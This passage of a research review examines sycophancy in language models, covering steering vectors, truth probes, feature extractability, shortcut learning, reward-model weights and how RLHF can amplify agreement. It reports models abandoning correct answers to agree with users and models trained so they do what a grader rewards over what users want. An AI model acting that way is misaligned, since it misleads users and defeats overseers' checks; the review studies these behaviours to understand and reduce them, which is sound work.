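| Change in factual sycophancy, own vector | 63 to 82 points | 22 points |
| Change in factual sycophancy, opinion vector | 63 to 82 points | 11 points |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, own vector | 63 to 82 points | 59 points |
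| Change in opinion sycophancy, factual vector | 63 to 82 points | 19 points |

Gemma seems to use nearly the same direction for both, while Llama uses mostly different ones. In Llama, before too many replies became unclassifiable, applying the two vectors with separate strengths reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector. The gap was smaller for factual sycophancy, at 9% compared with 11%. So a "sycophancy direction" found in one model may not have a counterpart in another.

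### What a sycophancy direction stands for

A sycophancy vector might represent the user's view, a disposition to agree, or how much the model relies on earlier text. It can't contain the user's specific belief, because the researcher adds the same vector whether the user has said "Sydney" or "hydrogen". It could still change how much the model uses that belief.

The explanation based on earlier text came up in 2023, after a steering experiment on Llama-2-7B. The experimenter built a vector from 5,000 pairs of texts. In each text, a user gives a short biography and an opinion, and the answer either agrees or disagrees. Adding the vector made the model less accurate on TruthfulQA, and subtracting it made the model more accurate.

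A reader suggested that the vector might only change how much the model relied on text more than 10 to 20 tokens back. The biography comes early and the question last, so a model that ignored the biography would usually answer better. The experimenter thought this unlikely because the vector pointed towards the model's internal representations of words such as "sycophancy" and "agree", and away from "truth" and "honesty". Adding the vector also made the model more likely to answer that it is better to sound good than to be correct.

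The TruthfulQA result is a stronger reply, because those questions come with no biography or stated opinion and almost no other earlier text. With the vector added, the model answered that fortune cookies come from China, a popular misconception. Neither reliance on earlier text nor the user's stated view can explain that answer. The vector may have pushed the model towards what people in general would accept.

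This reply leaves the question open for the attention heads in Genadi and colleagues' study, which do attend to particular parts of the conversation. Steering those heads could change how strongly the second answer depends on the user's doubt.

What a vector represents depends largely on the comparison that produced it:

| Study | What the researchers compared | What the vector most likely holds |
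|---|---|---|
| Buchan | The model is about to disagree or to agree | The coming "no" or "yes" |
| Baez and colleagues | The finished reply gives in or stands firm | Having given in |
| *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* | The user's opinion is wrong or right | The user's claim being false |
| *THESIS-MoE* | The answer fits or opposes an opinion, with the opinion present or neutralised | The effect of the stated opinion |

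Two of these "sycophancy directions" can have opposite effects. Removing the one in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* made models more sycophantic, raising the rate from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. This makes sense if the direction represents "this user is wrong", because the model would lose a signal that leads it to disagree. By contrast, subtracting a vector that represents giving in makes a model less sycophantic.

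The comparison in THESIS-MoE comes closest to isolating the user's view, because it keeps the question the same and varies whether the user gives an opinion. Most of the other vectors probably represent a tendency to agree or a judgement that the claim is false, so their effects are weak evidence of how strongly the user's belief drives the answer.

### Steering towards truth or away from agreement

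Genadi and colleagues compared steering towards truth with steering away from sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B. The truth direction came from earlier work on making models answer factual questions more accurately. Steering along it made the model's answers more accurate both before and after the user objected, but the model abandoned correct answers about as often as it did without steering. Steering away from sycophancy made it abandon them much less often. Steering towards truth can therefore help a model find the right answer without helping it keep that answer when a user objects.

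The average cosine between the two directions was slightly negative (−0.22), and about a third of the 32 most informative heads were the same for both. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* found much more overlap, with cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 between its directions for sycophancy and for false statements. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of comparison, since a direction for "the user's claim is false" should resemble a direction for falsehood, but a direction for abandoning an answer doesn't have to.

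Truth directions don't always improve accuracy. Ying and colleagues' general direction slightly lowered the odds of the right answer, although their more specific ones raised them. The comparison in Gemma covers only one small model and a user who expresses doubt without stating a belief, so it can't show whether truth or a stated user belief has more influence.

### A signal can be easy to read and have little effect

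In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the signal a truth probe detects affects the model's answer. They told Gemma-2-9B to judge statements incorrectly and fitted Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction at layer 20. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

A sparse autoencoder then broke the activations down into 16,384 features, each with its own direction $d_i$. The researchers ranked the features once by their overlap $|w^{\top}d_i|$ with the probe's direction $w$, and once by how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

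Finally, they removed groups of features and counted how many answers flipped. Every output was still "True" or "False", so the flips didn't come from incoherent text.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18% |
| 16 features near the top of both lists | 12% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 7% |
| 16 random features | 1% |

Removing 54 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 27% of answers. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed the probe's score most but flipped only 6% of answers. Removing 16 features chosen for both how strongly they activate and how much they overlap with the probe flipped 18%. A probe can therefore help locate features that affect the model's answers, but its weights alone are a poor guide.

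The direction influences the answer, but removing it didn't make the model more honest. In one test of 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so it had many more "True" answers to change, but they also changed at a higher rate, 12% compared with 4% of the "False" answers. In this task, the truth direction partly pushes answers towards "True", much as Buchan's vector pushes them towards "no".

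All of this comes from one layer of one model, and removing a signal can understate its role if copies exist elsewhere in the model. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found signs of such copies in a Gemma-2 model. They used system prompts describing characters who agree out of warmth, to win favour or to avoid conflict. Probes distinguished the three motives perfectly from layer 14 onwards, as expected when the prompt describes the character. Adding the direction for each motive to a neutral run reproduced 86% of the change in behaviour for warmth, 98% for winning favour and 40% for avoiding conflict. Removing the directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer.

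The effect of removing a direction also depends on the layer. The three characters were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, but removing their directions there did very little. Removing them a few layers later had about 80 times as much effect.

Probe accuracy is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether truth or the user's belief has more influence. A probe's AUROC depends on how far apart the two groups of activations are compared with the noise. The effect on the answer also depends on what the later layers do with that difference. For a small change $v$ in the activation, the change in the log-odds of an answer is roughly

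$$\Delta \approx g^{\top} v,$$

where $g$ measures how sensitive the log-odds are to each number in the activation. If $v$ is perpendicular to $g$, the signal can be perfectly readable and have no effect. The next table gives a made-up example in which the user's view is easier to read but truth matters more.

| | User's view | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two averages, in units of noise | 3 | 1.5 |
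| Probe's AUROC | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Change in log-odds per unit of distance | 0.1 | 1 |
| Change in log-odds from one average to the other | 0.3 | 1.5 |

How much of the variation in a model's activations a direction accounts for is also a poor guide to how much it affects what the model says. In Baez and colleagues' experiments, the direction that best separated sycophantic from other replies accounted for only 0.1% of the variation in Gemma and 84.7% in Llama, yet steering changed sycophancy more in Gemma. The steering vector may differ from the separating direction, but the contrast between the models is large.

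A fair comparison would require steering both signals on the same prompts while varying the user's view and the truth independently. Bajwa and Poesio's scaling, in which one unit moves the activations from one average to the other, would make the two effects comparable. No published study appears to have made this comparison between truth and a user's stated belief.

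## Whether training prefers features that are easier to extract

Steering can show which signals a finished model uses, but not why training led the model to use them. If the extractability argument is right, training leads models to rely on the features that are easiest to extract. Researchers have tested this mainly on small networks with planted features, because this lets them control how often each feature gives the right answer and how hard it is to compute.

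### Easy and less reliable, or hard and more reliable

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how often it agrees with the label. If the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the feature has the value $z$, this is

$$\rho = \Pr(y = \operatorname{sign}(z)).$$

A feature's availability is whatever makes a network more likely to use it than its predictivity alone would justify. Extractability and prominence can both contribute to availability.

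*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) compared an easy feature with a hard one. The inputs were strings of 32 bits. A weighted sum could read the easy feature from the first 16 bits, but the hard feature, in the other 16, required XOR, which no weighted sum can compute. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, so it had the same problem reading Noor's belief about the milk.

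Hermann and Lampinen kept the hard feature's agreement with the label at 90% and varied the easy feature's agreement from 50% to 100%. They then tested each trained network on data in which only one of the two features was informative. When the easy feature was close to chance, the networks relied on the hard one. But when the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the networks already relied on it more, although using it alone would produce twice as many errors as using the hard one. The networks were trained on only 256 examples, so they may have relied on the easy feature partly because they had too little data to learn the hard one.

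In another experiment, the networks classified images that could always be identified by either the object's colour or its shape. The trained networks represented colour much more clearly than shape. When either shape or texture was enough, they represented shape more clearly. Before training, a probe could already read colour best, then shape, then texture. Extractability therefore predicted which of two equally reliable features a network would represent more clearly after training.

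Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability systematically. They built each input from a "core" feature $z_c$ and a "shortcut" feature $z_s$, each with its own direction:

$$x = \alpha_c z_c w_c + \alpha_s z_s w_s.$$

Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more prominent without changing how often it is right. In other tests, the researchers passed the core feature through random nonlinear layers, which makes it harder to recover. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut to some extent, so they measured how much more a network relied on it.

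The core feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally reliable but more prominent, the networks relied on it more. They could still do so when the shortcut was right only 85% of the time, for example if $\alpha_s$ was 64 times as large as $\alpha_c$. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks had almost none, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it. In an image version, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and a standard vision network relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was less reliable.

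### The kernel explanation

A training step on one example also changes a network's output on other examples. The neural tangent kernel is a similarity function that records how strongly each example affects each other one. It can be split into directions, which are patterns of output across the training examples, and each direction $v_i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$. If a very wide network starts with outputs of zero and minimises squared error, the error left along a direction after training for time $t$ is

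$$\langle v_i, Y - f\rangle = e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i, Y\rangle,$$

where $Y$ holds the labels, $f$ holds the network's outputs and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The network learns directions with more weight first.

In a linear network, the amount of variation in the inputs along a feature's direction determines how fast the network learns that feature. In the earlier example of contrast pairs, the user's view had a variance of 9 and truth a variance of 4. If the labels depend partly on each, then by the time a linear network has removed 90% of its error along the user's-view direction, it has removed only 64% along the truth direction.

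With enough training, both errors disappear, so a difference in speed might not matter in the end. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, asked whether the preference survives. They studied linear networks trained on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut gives the right answer. If the cluster centres $\mu_k$ are perpendicular and every cluster has the same spread $\sigma^2$, the fully trained network gives cluster $k$'s direction a weight of size

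$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k|\mu_k|}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k|\mu_k|^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples. Take a cluster with 40% of the examples and another with 10%, both with centres of length 1. With a spread of 0.5, their weights are 0.44 and 0.17, so the common pattern still has far more influence after training. With a spread of 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.91, and the difference has almost gone.

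Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks. In a dataset where 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water, the directions with the most weight mainly represented the background, not the bird. This preference for the background could persist even when they controlled the network's margin, which is how far examples lie from its decision boundary. Earlier researchers treated a bias towards large margins as a main cause of shortcut learning.

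Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks have no availability bias, yet Lim and colleagues' linear network relies on the common pattern. These results appear to conflict, but Hermann and colleagues measured bias after subtracting the reliance that an ideal classifier would show. Lim and colleagues' network is the best least-squares fit to lopsided data, and its reliance on the common pattern causes trouble only when the mix of examples changes. Hermann and colleagues' proof also assumes that each cluster has very little spread, an assumption that Lim and colleagues consider risky for real data.

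### Fine-tuned language models

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Lovering, Jha and colleagues tested whether how easily a feature can be extracted from a pre-trained language model predicts whether the model will use it after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models to classify text by a target feature, which usually appeared alongside a rival feature, and varied how many training examples contained the rival without the target. They measured extractability by minimum description length. The models were more likely to rely on whichever feature had been more extractable before fine-tuning, even if it predicted the labels less well.

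Their models learned from labelled answers, whereas preference training usually works by reward. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) adapted the design to reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, using GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The model continued the opening words of a film review. A separate sentiment model rewarded positive text when a target feature was present in the prompt and negative text when it was absent. In one task, the target feature was a high score out of ten at the start of the prompt, and the rival feature was the word "review" after the score.

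The training prompts contained both features, neither feature, or the rival alone. Prompts with the rival alone are counterexamples, because a model that follows the rival writes positive text there and loses reward. Cruz and colleagues increased the share of counterexamples until the model earned a high reward on new prompts of this kind. They compared that share with the ratio

$$\frac{\text{description length of the rival}}{\text{description length of the target}}.$$

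A ratio below 1 means that the rival takes fewer bits than the target and is therefore easier to extract. This was so in the following three tasks:

| Target feature | Rival feature | Ratio | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| High score out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces near the start | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

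When the target was easier to extract than the rival, the model did well without any counterexamples in training. Without them, both features predict the reward perfectly, so only something like extractability can determine which one the model learns to use. Across tasks, the model trained this way earned more reward on prompts where the features disagreed if the target was relatively easier to extract. Cruz and colleagues found similar results with a larger GPT-2 and with a reward based on toxicity.

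The share of counterexamples also determines how predictive the rival is. At 1%, the rival agrees with the target on 99% of training prompts. In the first task, the rival took about a third fewer bits to extract than the target, yet 1% disagreement was enough to stop the model from following it. A small share of counterexamples can therefore overcome a moderate advantage in extractability. All these features were also visible in the wording, so a text classifier could in principle have read them, yet their extractability varied widely.

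But a high reward on counterexamples doesn't prove that the model learned the target feature. The training data never included prompts with the target feature alone. When Cruz and colleagues tested such prompts, training on more counterexamples clearly helped only in the task with scores. In the other tasks, the model may have learned to write positive text only when both features were present, a rule that fits every training prompt. Training against sycophancy could have a similar gap. If the data include users who believe false claims but no users who reject true ones, a model could learn to confirm only claims that are both true and believed.

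The result in the last row is even weaker. With many counterexamples, the model learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. That earns a high reward when the target is absent, and with 50% counterexamples the target is absent from three quarters of the training prompts. So the model stopped following the dash at 50%, but this doesn't show that it ever learned to count spaces.

Cruz and colleagues tested one planted competing feature at a time in small models, and they note that several features could interact in more complex ways in large models. They excluded training runs that did not earn a high reward even on prompts with neither feature. The target feature also determined the reward perfectly in every task, which is seldom true when rewards come from human preferences.

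### When the harder feature wins

More data can reverse the preference for easy features. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on parity features. A parity feature is a string of bits whose value depends on whether the number of ones in about half of its positions is odd or even. The network has to learn which positions count. Longer strings are harder because there are more possible sets of positions. Paren made features less predictive by flipping some of the answers at random.

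In one experiment, every input contained an 8-bit feature that was right 85% of the time and another feature of 6 to 12 bits whose accuracy varied. With at least 80,000 training examples, the transformer learned to use the more accurate feature in every case, even when it was longer. Simpler networks without attention did the same. So the preference Hermann and Lampinen found with 256 examples isn't a fixed property of neural networks.

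In other tests, the harder feature was at a disadvantage. Paren combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with a harder one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both transformers and simpler networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the reliable feature once it had 10 or more bits. When the easy features were as short as 2 bits, the networks struggled only when the reliable feature had 14 bits. Transformers handled unreliable labels better than the simpler networks did, but had more trouble with long features.

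More varied data could also slow the transformer's learning. In 10,000 training steps, it learned a perfectly reliable 16-bit feature from 8,000 repeated examples, but failed to learn any feature longer than 10 bits when every example was new. A network can therefore end up relying on an easier feature because training ends before it finds the harder one. But random bits lack the structure of language, and a language model has already learned many of the features that fine-tuning might use.

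### A hint against the model's own answer

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, came closer to a test with users' beliefs. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic problems such as (36 + 22) × 6, each with four possible answers and a hint passed on by the user, such as "Another person suggested D." They rewarded only correct answers. They varied how often the training hints were right, then tested each trained model on 512 questions with wrong hints.

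| Training hints that were right | Effect of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|
| No hints | Close to none |
| 10% or 25% | Close to none |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model followed nearly all of them |

Rewarding only true answers can therefore produce a model that gives whatever answer is in the hint. Correct arithmetic would have been rewarded every time, while following hints in the 50% condition was rewarded only half the time.

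In training, the user's view competes with the answer the model works out, not with the truth itself, and that answer is only as predictive as the model is accurate. If a small model gets most of the sums wrong, a hint that is right half the time may be a better guide than its own answer. So although this looks like a less predictive feature winning because it is easier, the hint may be the more predictive feature available to the model. Hints that were right 25% of the time gave no useful information, because guessing among four options succeeds just as often, and this fits the table. A larger model that does these sums easily might ignore the same hints. Soubki and colleagues didn't measure how easily a probe could read either signal.

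They describe the change with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Give each response a score $s$ for some trait, such as 1 if it follows the hint and 0 if not. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training update multiplies the response's probability. The average amount of the trait, $T$, then changes by

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s].$$

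Suppose 40% of responses follow the hint, and an update multiplies the probability of these responses by 1.3 on average and the probability of the rest by 0.8. The share that follows the hint then rises by $0.4 \times 1.3 - 0.4 = 0.12$, to 52%. In the hint experiment, adding up these changes gave totals within 0.033 of the measured ones.

The equation accounts for a change from one update to the next but can't forecast a whole training run. It shows that a trait can spread without being rewarded itself, as long as it tends to occur in responses that training reinforces. It also shows that the starting behaviour matters, because a trait that never appears in any response can't spread. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a related effect, in which an early lead grows, so what a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try first. Training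 could therefore favour a feature because the model already acts on it, even if another feature is just as easy to read.

### Easier to extract but less used

Training can also make a feature easier to extract while reducing the model's reliance on it. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied how BERT, an earlier language model, decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models often learn to answer "yes" when every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The judge near the lawyer slept" and "The lawyer slept".

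Researchers can discourage the shortcut by training a weak model that picks it up, then giving less weight to the examples the weak model gets right. Mendelson and Belinkov measured how well a linear probe could read word overlap from the main model's activations. Their compression score is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe, divided by the number needed with one, so a higher score means word overlap is easier to extract. The results below are for one of the more effective methods.

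| BERT model | Overlap in any order: compression | Accuracy on misleading pairs | Overlap in sequence: compression | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.9 | Not tested | 1.9 | Not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 39% | 3.2 | 7% |
| Debiased fine-tuning | 4.9 | 74% | 4.7 | 58% |

The debiased model relied much less on the shortcut, yet the shortcut was easier to read from its activations, possibly because a model has to detect the overlap to discount it. The two measures didn't match perfectly, since another method reached a compression of 4.6 with only 53% accuracy on misleading pairs.

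In Hermann and Lampinen's small networks, by contrast, a probe could read the hard feature reliably only when the network used it, but could read the easy feature fairly well even when that feature was useless for the task. If the user's view is easier to read after preference training, the model may therefore have learned either to follow that view or to resist it. To test the extractability argument, researchers need to measure how easily a probe can read the user's view and the truth before preference training, then see which one the trained model uses.

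### Which traits spread in reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments concern one narrow task at a time, whereas developers train language models on many. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

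Variety in training environments could matter because it limits reinforcement of tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose training reinforces 1,000 successful responses, spread evenly over 10 environments. Such a trick can be reinforced at most 100 times. With 100 environments, the limit drops to 10. A strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced up to 1,000 times in either case, so it may overtake the local tricks even if the model seldom uses it at first.

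*Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is almost a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required diversity by roughly the same factor.

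The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and found that versions with more reinforcement learning more often did what the grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so this result doesn't refute the prediction.

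The prediction about variety doesn't depend on the user's view being easier to extract than the truth. It also doesn't by itself favour approval-tracking over honesty, because telling the truth also works across many environments, provided their graders can recognise a true answer.

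## What preference training rewards: truth, the user's view or the grader's view

How much extractability can affect what a model learns from preference training depends on how often users in the training data are wrong and what raters choose in those cases. A reward model with two weights is enough to show this.

### A reward model with two weights

Suppose a reward model gives a reply $a$ points for agreeing with the user and $t$ points for being true. Most reward models convert points into predicted choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between the two replies' points:

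$$\Pr(\text{raters choose reply 1 over reply 2}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the raters' choices. If raters choose one reply over another with probability $p$, its score has to be $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ points higher than the other's.

When the user correctly believes that Canberra is the capital, the reply "Canberra" gets a reward of $a + t$ and "Sydney" gets zero. If raters choose "Canberra" 90% of the time, then $a + t = \ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$. More comparisons of this kind make the estimate of the sum more precise, but they can't separate $a$ from $t$.

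When the user believes that Sydney is the capital, "Sydney" earns $a$ and "Canberra" earns $t$. These conflict cases fix the difference $a - t$, which together with the sum gives both weights:

| How often raters choose the agreeing reply when the user is wrong | $a - t$ | $a$ | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.41 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 40% | −0.41 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| No such comparisons | Unknown | Any split of 2.20 | Any split of 2.20 |

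At 40%, raters usually choose the true reply, yet agreement still earns 0.90 points. So evidence that raters like agreement when all else is equal shows only that $a$ is positive. The reward model favours a sycophantic reply only if $a$ is larger than $t$.

If the training data contains no cases where agreeing with the user conflicts with the truth, extractability can decide how the reward model divides weight between the two. Suppose the model represents agreement along a direction of length 1.5 and truth along a perpendicular direction of length 1, and training starts with both weights at zero. Each step of gradient descent then raises the agreement weight $a$ and the truth weight $t$ in proportion to the squared lengths, 2.25 to 1, and training ends with $a = 1.52$ and $t = 0.68$. When the user is wrong, this reward model predicts that raters will choose the agreeing reply over the true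 one 70% of the time.

A small number of conflict cases can remove this freedom. With $n$ of them, the standard error of $a - t$ is about $1/\sqrt{0.24\,n}$, which is 0.65 for 10 comparisons, 0.20 for 100 and 0.06 for 1,000. A hundred are just about enough to distinguish 0.41 from zero. Preference datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so one conflict case in a thousand could be enough. Similarly, a counterexample rate of 1% was enough in one of Cruz and colleagues' tasks.

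That estimate assumes that the same two weights apply to every topic and that the reward model can distinguish true answers from false ones. If it can't, agreement with the user may be the best guide available, as the hints may have been in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

A learner could also be unable to treat agreement and truth as separate things. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, studied an extreme case. When a user is wrong, let raters approve of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of correction with probability $p_H$. The learner has only one number, $\theta$, for the approval it expects from agreeing, and has to expect $1-\theta$ from correcting. If it agrees in a share $\pi$ of cases, the value of $\theta$ that best fits its experience is

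$$\theta = \pi\, p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H),$$

and it prefers to agree whenever $\theta$ is above 0.5. Suppose raters approve of 90% of corrections and 60% of agreeing replies. Then $\theta = 0.1 + 0.5\pi$, so a learner that already agrees more than 80% of the time will keep agreeing, although corrections would earn more approval. A learner with two separate estimates would switch. The single-number learner is certain to become honest only if raters approve of most corrections and disapprove of most sycophantic replies ($p_H > 0.5 > p_S$). Language models can represent agreement and truth separately, so the trap should not apply to them in this strict form, but a model that can barely read truth might come close to it.

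### What raters choose

Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found sycophancy in all five of the leading assistants it tested. In existing preference data, raters were more likely to choose a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models also sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one. This makes $a$ positive, but a preference that appears only sometimes doesn't show that $a$ exceeds $t$.

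In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sorted the user claims in three datasets of human choices by whether they deserved agreement. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and rated each reply on a seven-step scale from "strong challenge" to "explicit validation". The margins below are the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more validating reply, minus the percentage in which they chose the less validating one.

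| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | Users of an open website | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for validation therefore comes from cases where the user's claim is true. In the two-weight example, these comparisons determine only the sum $a + t$. They could still cause sycophancy indirectly if a reward model learns to reward agreement from choices that raters made because the reply was true, and extractability could affect whether this happens.

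On the invalid claims, which are conflict cases, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured validation, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. These claims are moral or interpersonal, so a language model judged which were invalid, without an answer key like the one for capital cities. Across all types of claim, the chosen replies in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF were only slightly more likely than the rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement.

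### When optimisation amplifies agreement

A reward model that favours agreement affects users only after a developer optimises a language model against it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes agreement more common. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with a separate reward model.) They assume that training reaches its ideal end point, where the probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

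$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes for reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a prompt in which the user is wrong, and let $A$ be 1 if the reply endorses the user's view and 0 if it corrects it. The agreement rate then changes by exactly

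$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(A,\, e^{\beta r}\right).$$

This is the Price equation that Soubki and colleagues used, with $e^{\beta r}/Z$ as the factor by which training multiplies a reply's probability. Under weak optimisation, the condition for agreement to become more common reduces to comparing two averages:

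$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r \mid A=1] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r \mid A=0].$$

In the two-weight example, training makes the model more likely to repeat the user's mistake when $a > t$. Suppose the original model tells the mistaken user "Sydney" 20% of the time, or odds of 0.25. Training multiplies these odds by $e^{\beta(a-t)}$. If $a - t = 0.41$, the rate rises to 27% at $\beta = 1$ and 46% at $\beta = 3$. If $a - t = -0.41$, it falls to 14% at $\beta = 1$. The same multipliers change the rate much less if the original model is sure of the correct answer and almost never says "Sydney".

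Real replies vary more than this. When $\beta$ is large, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can dominate $e^{\beta r}$, so strong optimisation can increase agreement even when correcting replies receive higher rewards on average.

Shapira and colleagues then traced the gap in average reward back to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices correctly, the gap has the same sign as the average log-odds over pairs of one agreeing reply $y_1$ and one correcting reply $y_0$:

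$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right],$$

where $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that raters choose the agreeing reply. A simple majority for agreement isn't enough. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but $B = 0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 3.89 \approx -0.02$, so weak optimisation would slightly reduce it.

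Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies whenever the user's view is false:

$$r_{\text{corr}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[e^{\beta r}\mid A=1]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[e^{\beta r}\mid A=0]}\right\}.$$

In the example, $\lambda = 0.41$ and the agreement rate stays at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the original model, the corrected policy is closest to the one training would otherwise have produced. They haven't tested the correction in training. It doesn't remove any sycophancy the model already had. To use it, a developer would need to know which users are wrong and have a detector of agreement that the model can't learn to evade.

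Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, then scored the replies with public reward models. The correcting replies scored higher on average on most questions, but the agreeing replies scored higher on 30% to 40% of them. The researchers also took several replies from a language model and picked the one with the highest score. Choosing from a larger number of replies made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing replies scored higher, and less common on the rest.

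### Comparing models before and after preference training

Shapira and colleagues take the starting rate of agreement as given. *Don't Blame The Preferences*, from November 2026, measured how sycophantic models were before preference training. It tested three open models with published versions from several stages of training: a base version trained to predict text, one fine-tuned on example replies, one trained on preferences, and the final release. The factual test counts how often a model drops a correct answer after rebuttals, some of which cite invented support. The opinion test counts how often it agrees with views in a user's biography, and the social test measures excessive validation and reluctance to give direct advice.

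| Test and model | Base | After example replies | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, SmolLM3 3B | 66% | 53% | 48% | 43% |
| Factual, OLMo 3 7B | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Factual, Tülu 3 8B | 59% | 51% | 45% | 46% |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| Social, SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
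| Social, OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Social, Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. The largest increase after fine-tuning on example replies, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

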